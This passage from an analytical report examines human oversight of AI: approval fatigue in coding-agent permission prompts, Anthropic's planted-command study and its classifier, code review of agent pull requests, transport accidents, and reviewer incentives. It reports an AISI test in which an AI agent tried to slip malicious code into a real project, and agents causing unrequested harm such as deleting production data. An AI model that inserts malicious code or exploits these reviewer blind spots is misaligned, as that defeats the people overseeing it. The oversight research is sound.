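Two features of the design probably made the light look more useful than it would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three models were checking mistakes that another model had not necessarily made, whereas real errors may be ones that all the models share. The recommendations were also wrong half the time. Suppose a red light appears on 90 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of correct ones. A red light then means a 90 per cent chance of an error if half the recommendations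 are wrong, but only about a 16 per cent chance if 2 per cent are wrong. Doctors who find that most red lights are false may start to ignore them.

Even so, the remedy tested in this trial had the most encouraging result of any covered here for wrong advice. The traffic light gave doctors an imperfect second opinion from systems that had not written the advice, whereas an explanation gives the reviewer more material from the system under review.

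### When independent evidence works

A second source helps only if the reviewer can use it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

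The people judging hotel reviews had the whole text, but they couldn't tell genuine reviews from fake ones, so reading it barely helped them judge whether the AI was right. The people looking at pictures of birds could see when a label didn't fit. A company can find out which situation its reviewers are in by having them do a sample of the work without the AI. If they do badly, showing them the original material alongside the AI's output won't make them able to catch its mistakes reliably.

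People may also fail to use evidence they could understand. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 doctors in two experiments to treat a series of 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

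In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated ones recovered. The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others, and at the end they still judged it more effective in the first group. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. On a scale from zero (useless) to 100 (completely effective), the doctors rated it 68 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 47 for the rest.

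Following the labels helped to hide the mistake. Testing whether a drug works requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and in the first experiment the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "sensitive" patients untreated. The ratings for this group, 68 and 70 in the two experiments, were also close to the recovery rate among treated patients, which suggests that many doctors judged the drug by how often patients recovered after taking it. A simple table of recoveries with and without the drug under each label would have made the error easy to see.

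The task was artificial. The doctors had no medical history to consult, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so they may reasonably have assumed that it had. But doctors in real clinics often get even less feedback. An organisation that expects its staff to learn from outcomes should have someone collect and compare them, including some from cases where staff did not follow the AI.

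A reviewer has a good chance of catching an error if there is evidence of it that does not come from the AI, she knows enough to interpret that evidence, and she looks at it before accepting the output. A radiologist can find a bleed that the software missed if she reads the whole scan and not just the regions it marked. Grigorev could also have caught the error if he had read Terraform's list before he let the command run.

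## Does review hold up across many approvals?

The doctors in the medical trials judged between six and 60 cases each, and that was their only task. A programmer who works with a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, most of them harmless, while trying to get something else done. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering so many requests. Ordinary records can't show how many dangerous requests people approve because of it, so Anthropic tested people by planting a dangerous request.

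### One dangerous command per session

The 13.6 per cent figure that Willison reported comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace permission prompts for most users. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

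Only 143 testers refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had refused. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction from these.

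| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Adding the classifier raises the testers' hit rate by 76 percentage points. The testers add 0.6 points to what the classifier would stop alone, or one extra command for every 175 sessions. All of those sessions contained a dangerous command, which most ordinary sessions presumably don't.

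The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, catching six of the 116 and letting the other 110 through. If they had refused 13.6 per cent of the 116, they would have caught about 16. That shortfall is too large to put down to chance, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

### How much of this is fatigue

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. It could reflect approval fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the organisers chose at random when the dangerous command appeared.

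Fatigue may explain the whole decline, but it doesn't explain why fresh testers approved 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Breaks, rotation and shorter queues might get a tired reviewer back to catching 17 per cent of them, but most would still get through. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may never have treated the prompts as decisions that mattered.

They had some excuse, since the code wasn't theirs, they had no data to lose, and a person in a test environment might reasonably assume that a bad command would do no harm. People guarding their own work may do better, though Grigorev had his own database at stake and still let his agent's command run. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obvious, both of which should have made them more likely to catch it. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the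 study can't show whether some people are consistently better at this than others, which an employer choosing reviewers would want to know.

Anthropic makes the product and gains if people accept the automated check. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes. An independent team should repeat the experiment with people working on their own projects, but those people would need a hit rate more than six times the testers' to match the classifier.

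A more serious omission is the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Anthropic says that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But it doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct. A wrong block may do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

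Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. A model graded the harm. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

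### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves nothing

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click through by reflex.

A high approval rate, such as the 97 per cent here, is compatible with perfect review and with no review at all. If ten of every 1,000 requests are harmful, the 30 that a user rejects could include all ten or none of them. The planted commands are evidence of careless clicking. Without them, the 97 per cent could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything bad.

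Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they will push back when they have something they can judge. This isn't a hit rate either, because some of the rejected plans may have been good, and reading a plan may have made a user realise that they wanted something else.

A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, and the user is the best judge of whether that is what they want. A permission prompt usually shows one line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and concludes that these single-command prompts, which dominate commercial products, give people the least information for deciding, while plans and diffs (the lines a change would add and remove) give the most.

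A reviewer can't always tell what a command will do by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt didn't tell the user enough, so even an alert reviewer would have struggled.

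### Where to ask for human judgement

Developers seem to intervene mostly when an agent departs from what they meant, and less often when it does something dangerous. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervene, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51 per cent said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands may simply be rarer, but developers are also well placed to notice a misunderstanding, because they know what they meant and the agent can't look it up.

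This suggests asking people to approve goals, scope and a few consequential actions, and leaving routine commands to permissions and automated checks. However, an agent may still depart from an approved plan, as Grigorev found. Many developers in the survey wanted an agent to check in when it departs from the plan, but this helps only if the agent also shows what the new step would do.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is a sensible extra check, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the same one-line prompt to work better when the stakes are higher.

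Another option is to let users write rules in advance so they don't have to decide in the middle of a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, and compared approving each action, having a model review each one, and following policies the user had written about consequences. The users' own policies blocked fewer overreaching actions than either of the other methods. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them at the time. Writing a good rule requires foreseeing what an agent might do, which is hard for someone who has mainly thought about the task.

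Many users have in effect written rules without thinking of them as policy. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of those who used Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Sixty-two per cent of users had either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. Clicking "don't ask again" can remove the check from every later session, and someone may do it because they have decided that the commands are safe or because they are tired of being asked. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that tools not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

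### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Programmers who work with agents have to check both the code the agent writes and the actions it takes along the way. A command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the less careful code reviewers, the figure was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A manager who sees programmers carefully review an agent's code therefore can't assume that they also read the permission prompts.

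Some of these approvals may be sensible, because a familiar command that can do no damage doesn't need close review. "At least one of seven" is also a low threshold. The proportion who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools. But developers don't seem to match their effort carefully to the risk. The 65 whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others did for six of the seven types of action.

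Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't show what caused the difference, but it gives employers and legislators little reason to expect that making overseers aware of a risk will make them more careful.

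One habit, inspecting diffs, did go with closer review. Developers who inspected them were less likely to wave through destructive commands, changes to production settings, or access to secrets or private data. They may be more careful in general, or a diff may help by giving them something definite to check. An experiment that showed half the users a preview of each command's effects could tell these explanations apart.

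Sixty-nine per cent of the developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20 per cent logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have trouble finding out afterwards what they had approved.

Some developers may be replacing approval with another kind of supervision. Fifty-seven per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. These users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. Monitoring may be a better use of their attention when the agent drifts off task over several minutes, but it won't stop a deletion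 that finishes before they have read the line.

All these answers are self-reported. Wu and colleagues recruited developers through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions as careless, duplicated or otherwise suspect. The percentages for these 203 people may not hold for developers in general.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

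Public records show what reviewers do as well as what they say. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a programmer or agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. Others can comment on it, approve it or ask for revisions before someone merges it into the project.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 61 per cent had received no review. AI tools alone had reviewed 59 per cent of the rest. Many of these projects may not review much of anything, so it is fairer to compare the agents' pull requests with human ones in the same projects. There, by the paper's own counts, at least one person reviewed 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the human ones. The larger difference was in what people wrote. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work were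 instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 per cent on human work.

Review practice has also changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, roughly the rate for pull requests written by people. In 40 per cent of agent pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as the author. The case for counting them as the author is strong, because they share any misunderstanding that went into the instructions, but they also know best what the code was supposed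 to do.

### Whether reviewers grow lax or learn to trust

A reviewer might start out careful and become less so after a few dozen harmless changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. On average, they approved 30.1 per cent of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second half. Both figures are low because many reviews only leave comments. The reviewers also left 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

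Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people got used to agents' code and stopped looking hard at it. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If agents were improving, or if reviewers had learned to give them clearer instructions, approving more and commenting less would be reasonable.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the wording of 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. They expected tired reviewers to write vaguer comments but found no steady decline in vocabulary, technical detail or the share of comments that asked for something specific. The comments also stayed about the same length. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments seem to have been as precise as before, though a reviewer can write a good comment and still miss other faults.

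The later history of approved code is better evidence. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, checked how often maintainers reversed a merged change within 90 days, using the same collection of pull requests. They reversed 11.5 per cent of human changes. The table shows the reversal rates for four agents alongside the change in approval that Yu and colleagues measured.

| Agent | Change in reviewers' approval rate | Merged changes reversed within 90 days |
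|---|---:|---:|
| GitHub Copilot | +9.1 points | 12.5% |
| Devin | +3.8 points | 14.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | +1.8 points | 6.1% |
| Cursor | −1.4 points | 11.4% |

Approval rose most for Copilot, whose changes maintainers reversed no less often than people's. If reviewers had been learning which agents deserved their trust, we might expect it to rise most for Codex, whose changes maintainers reversed about half as often as people's. This is only a hint that reviewers weren't learning this, because a low reversal rate doesn't show that an agent was getting better during those months, only Copilot's rise is clearly more than chance, and developers give different agents different work.

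The reversal rates are fairly reassuring. Except for Devin's, the agents' merged changes were reversed about as often as human ones, or less often. But maintainers only reverse a change after noticing a problem, so a change with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success. The figures all come from popular public projects in 2025 and from agents that their makers have since replaced.

### What people and models find in code

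Monperrus's argument for ending mandatory review of most changes depends on agents finding what human reviewers find. When testers and a classifier judged the same commands, the humans added almost nothing, but human reviewers seem to add more in code review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's reviews of 240 pull requests with the 739 suggestions human reviewers had made on them. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes but found only 10 per cent of the problems that people had raised. Around 40 per cent of its additional comments identified real problems that the human reviewers had not mentioned. The model is old, and newer ones would surely find more, but in this study the human reviewers and ChatGPT each found many problems that the other missed.

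*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects. Developers adopted 56.5 per cent of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6 per cent of those that AI reviewers suggested. In a sample of the rejected AI suggestions, about 29 per cent were wrong. In another 24 per cent, the developer fixed the issue differently, so the AI reviewer had probably found a real problem.

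The adoption rates understate the AI reviewers' contribution, because the AI made far more suggestions than people did. Based on the totals in the paper, developers adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones. But they also had to deal with about 73,000 unused AI suggestions, compared with 11,000 from people. Sorting through that many can easily use up the attention an automated reviewer is meant to save.

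*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which engineers saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised in review. Reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's fix as well as their colleague's code. They took the extra work seriously rather than clicking through by reflex, and Meta had to reduce it. The delay disappeared when the company hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them.

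Human reviewers also ask what code is for and why it was written that way, which AI reviewers rarely do. Such questions made up 31 per cent of people's comments on human-written code and 17 per cent of their comments on agents' code. Over 95 per cent of the AI reviewers' comments concerned improvements or defects. A question such as "why are we removing this?" can reveal that nobody wanted a change, even if it works perfectly.

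### The missing experiment

None of this shows how many defects people catch in agent-written code. To find out, researchers could plant faults in a long series of agent-written changes, much as the medical trials did with diagnoses, and track programmers' hit rates and false-alarm rates over the series.

Several experiments come close to testing whether review holds up across many approvals. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some of it to an AI tool. Participants looked at the code labelled as AI-written for up to 60 per cent longer, but their eyes moved over it in much the same way, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers chose not to count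 the faults participants found. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of code with planted problems, some with the help of a review by ChatGPT. With that help, they found more minor problems, but it made no significant difference to how many serious ones they found. The experiment did not test them over a long series of changes.

Researchers still consider this question open. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and automation bias among people who review AI-written pull requests, especially junior and mid-level reviewers. Until those studies are done, a company that wants to know whether its own reviewers still catch faults after many approvals will have to test them with planted faults.

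Recent tests of automated reviewers are more precise and suggest how to use people's limited attention. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models that had to explain their verdict and propose a fix accepted only 0.8 per cent of buggy programs but wrongly rejected 16 per cent of correct ones. If 20 changes in 1,000 contained a bug, a model with those error rates would reject nearly all 20, along with about 157 good changes. A person would then review about 177 changes instead of 1,000, and about one in nine would have a bug, compared with one in 50 before. Reviewers who find bugs that often are less likely to approve changes out of habit. However, the bugs were planted in benchmark programs, so results on a company's own code are likely to be worse.

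### A reviewer who said no

In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a human maintainer recognised the problem and refused to approve the code.

The maintainer was in a much better position than someone answering permission prompts. The code came from a stranger, the maintainer could read it before deciding, and refusing it didn't delay their own work. One catch doesn't show how often review succeeds, and AISI itself warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as backup. Automated monitoring can't simply take the maintainer's place, because it has weaknesses too. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that the tool often missed serious security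 flaws. But maintainers can give a stranger's code this much attention only while there isn't too much of it. If agents begin to send hundreds of contributions a week, nearly all harmless, maintainers will be in much the same position as the testers who had already answered 50 prompts.

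## Does the overseer have the time, authority and motive to step in?

The maintainer who refused the agent's malicious code had time to decide and little to lose by saying no. Other overseers notice a failure with only a second left to act, have a stop control that doesn't undo the damage, or face personal consequences for objecting. Much of the best evidence about time and power comes from transport, where investigators can reconstruct an accident to a fraction of a second.

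### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An AI driving system that Uber was still developing controlled the car, and one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

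| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---:|---|
| about 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| about 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded |
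| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but didn't predict that she would walk in front of the car. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no warning during that second. After it, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not do that, so the system sounded the alarm and planned to slow down gently. The car travelled about 3.6 metres between the alarm and the impact at 39 miles per hour.

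Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two companies' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo's simulations were based on perfectly working sensors, but a British test organisation, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

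With these systems off, Uber relied on Vasquez. She had spent 34 per cent of the driving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death if she had been watching the road, but the alarm came too late for her to do so.

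The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed several of Uber's failings as contributing factors. The company had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Uber knew that some operators broke its phone policy, having caught 18 of them in the eleven months to February 2018. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's.

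### Who answered for the crash

Sheila Polk, a county attorney, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a letter to that office, Polk (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and the show was playing on a different phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

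When Uber removed the second operator, it gave the remaining one that person's job of recording unusual events, now on a tablet. Vasquez therefore had two jobs, although the prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. But the tablet's data show that she wasn't using it just before the crash, so the extra task doesn't explain why she was looking down.

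Vasquez only partly fits what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because she probably could have stopped the car. But only Uber could have restored the second operator, checked the recordings or found a way to keep the Volvo's automatic braking switched on. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. An operator who watched the road would have had more time to respond, but would have had to keep watching for hours while almost nothing went wrong. Summarizing the research on monitoring automation for failures, the NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task".

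### Pilots who did not know the cause

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved conventional automation, not AI. Flight-control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off. The Phnom Penh Post reports that the pilots of Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, had no information about MCAS in their flight manual or training.

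The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what the crew faced. One sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots could reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS would start again five seconds after they released the switches. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in one six-minute period. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, which they countered only partly. All 189 people on board died.

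Two cutout switches would have stopped MCAS by disconnecting the motor that moved the tail. Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* Boeing's position that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. Boeing had assumed during certification that pilots would respond immediately, and AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed time as three seconds. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator that reproduced only the tail's movement, not the alarms that a faulty sensor would cause. Those pilots therefore had a much easier problem to diagnose than the Lion Air crew, who also had alarms about speed and altitude. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew did not understand the failure or know how to resolve it. They also criticised how the crew managed the emergency,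 so the missing information may be only part of the explanation.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people, should have been better prepared. The NTSB has pointed out that Boeing had given every operator information about MCAS four months earlier. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* adds that regulators ordered airlines to give pilots specific instructions but not formal training. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the pilots discussed the cutout switches, then apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric controls for adjusting the tail, which was still set to push the nose down. The pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, they seem to have reconnected the electric controls and made two brief corrections.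 Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB maintains that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. But the crew found the right switches and still lost the aircraft. Anyone who designs a stop control for an aircraft or a software agent should check whether a person can still repair the damage after using it.

### A crew that recovered

Aviation also shows that trained crews can recover from automation failures. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same difference between the sensors, shaking control column and repeated pushes. After countering several pushes, the pilots noticed that the aircraft was adjusting its own tail to force the nose down, and the captain disconnected the system with the cutout switches. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew worked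 through three checklists and adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight.

These pilots needed to recognise that the tail was moving by itself and know which switches would stop it, but they didn't need to know about MCAS or its faulty sensor. They also had time to test their diagnosis by turning the system back on. This is good evidence for defenders of human oversight, because it shows that training in a general type of failure can prepare people for a cause nobody has told them about. But only one of the three crews that had this kind of fault landed safely. Three crews are too few to estimate a success rate, but enough to show that Boeing shouldn't have counted on a prompt and correct response.

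After the successful recovery, the captain told an engineer about the conflicting displays and a warning light, but the Indonesian investigators found no record in the aircraft's logs of the continuous shaking or the use of the checklist for a tail that moves by itself. The next crew took off with the fault still there.

### Comparing warning time with response time

These accidents suggest a test that an organisation can apply before it relies on a person to step in. The organisation measures the time between the first warning the person can see and the harm. It then adds up the time the person needs to notice the warning, understand it and act, and the time the action takes to work. If this total is longer than the time between the warning and the harm, the person can't prevent the harm, however well they do the job.

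In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, but the car needed about two seconds to stop. An operator who relied on the alarm would have had too little time to stop the car, even with instant reactions, though one who watched the road would probably have had enough. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds, so a driver would have had just over a second to respond before the car braked by itself.

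The Lion Air crew had minutes, but spent them countering one push after another while trying to make sense of several alarms. For failures like this, an organisation needs to measure how long people take to understand what is wrong when faced with all the alarms a real failure would set off.

A company should look at its overseers' slowest responses as well as the typical one. Suppose a coding agent releases a faulty change to a few customers and then, ten minutes after the first alert, to everyone else. In unannounced drills, the typical engineer notices the alert, finds the cause and stops the release in four minutes, but one engineer in ten takes more than twelve. The company should expect to miss the deadline at least a tenth of the time, even though the typical response is well within it. The share could be higher at night or after four false alerts that day.

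An approval prompt gives the overseer time to decide, because the agent waits for an answer. Grigorev could have taken an hour to reply, but once he let the command run, he was in the same position as someone watching a car drive itself. People who supervise agents without approving each step need enough time to intervene, and designers can provide it by delaying the harm. If deleted data stays recoverable for a day, someone who notices the deletion after an hour can still restore it.

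Designers can also make warnings come earlier, but earlier warnings are often less certain and cause more false alarms. Uber dealt with this trade-off by withholding the warning for one second, when it might still have helped the operator a little. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, limited its test cars to 25 miles per hour, and reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. If no warning can come early enough, the system needs an automatic response, as Bainbridge argued, and nobody should describe the person watching it as the safeguard.

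### When overseers follow the company's interests

The pilots had a strong motive to correct the software because their own lives depended on it. A reviewer in an office may be protecting strangers from a decision that suits the reviewer's employer. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in Italy and Germany to test whether professionals in that position would correct discriminatory advice from an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

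The researchers asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers to show how well they would do a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train machine-learning models to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and moderately favoured Germans, while the "fair" models ignored gender and nationality.

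Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to see grades from a fair model and 477 to see grades from a generic one. They told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on the performance of one applicant they had chosen.

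Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the generic AI's advice as readily as the fair AI's, despite the warning.

They often overrode the AI, though. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Their overrides didn't remove its bias, so an employer can't treat frequent overrides as proof that its staff are correcting discrimination.

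Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that one reason was that they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well.

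All 13 were volunteers, and the experiment had no real employer or company policy, so it can't show that loyalty to a company caused the discrimination. But a real employer might well prefer the discriminatory AI. The generic lending model was right about 92 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for the fair one, and the gap was similar for hiring. The researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants. If they held up in practice, a manager who cared only about accurate predictions would choose the generic model, and a reviewer who put the company first would have little reason to object.

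EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations write clear rules for overriding the AI, check the overrides for bias, and monitor the decisions' results. These measures would help reviewers who don't know what their employer wants. If the employer benefits from the bias, someone outside the organisation may have to check the results.

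### What saying no costs the overseer

An organisation should also compare what happens to reviewers after they reject something with what happens after they approve it. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an agent's change will cause €100,000 of damage, and a pause to investigate would cost €2,000. The pause is worth it for the company, because the expected damage is €5,000. But in 19 cases out of 20, the programmer will find nothing wrong and will have to explain the delay. If the manager complains about each delay but seldom traces damage back to the reviewer, the programmer has good reason to approve the change.

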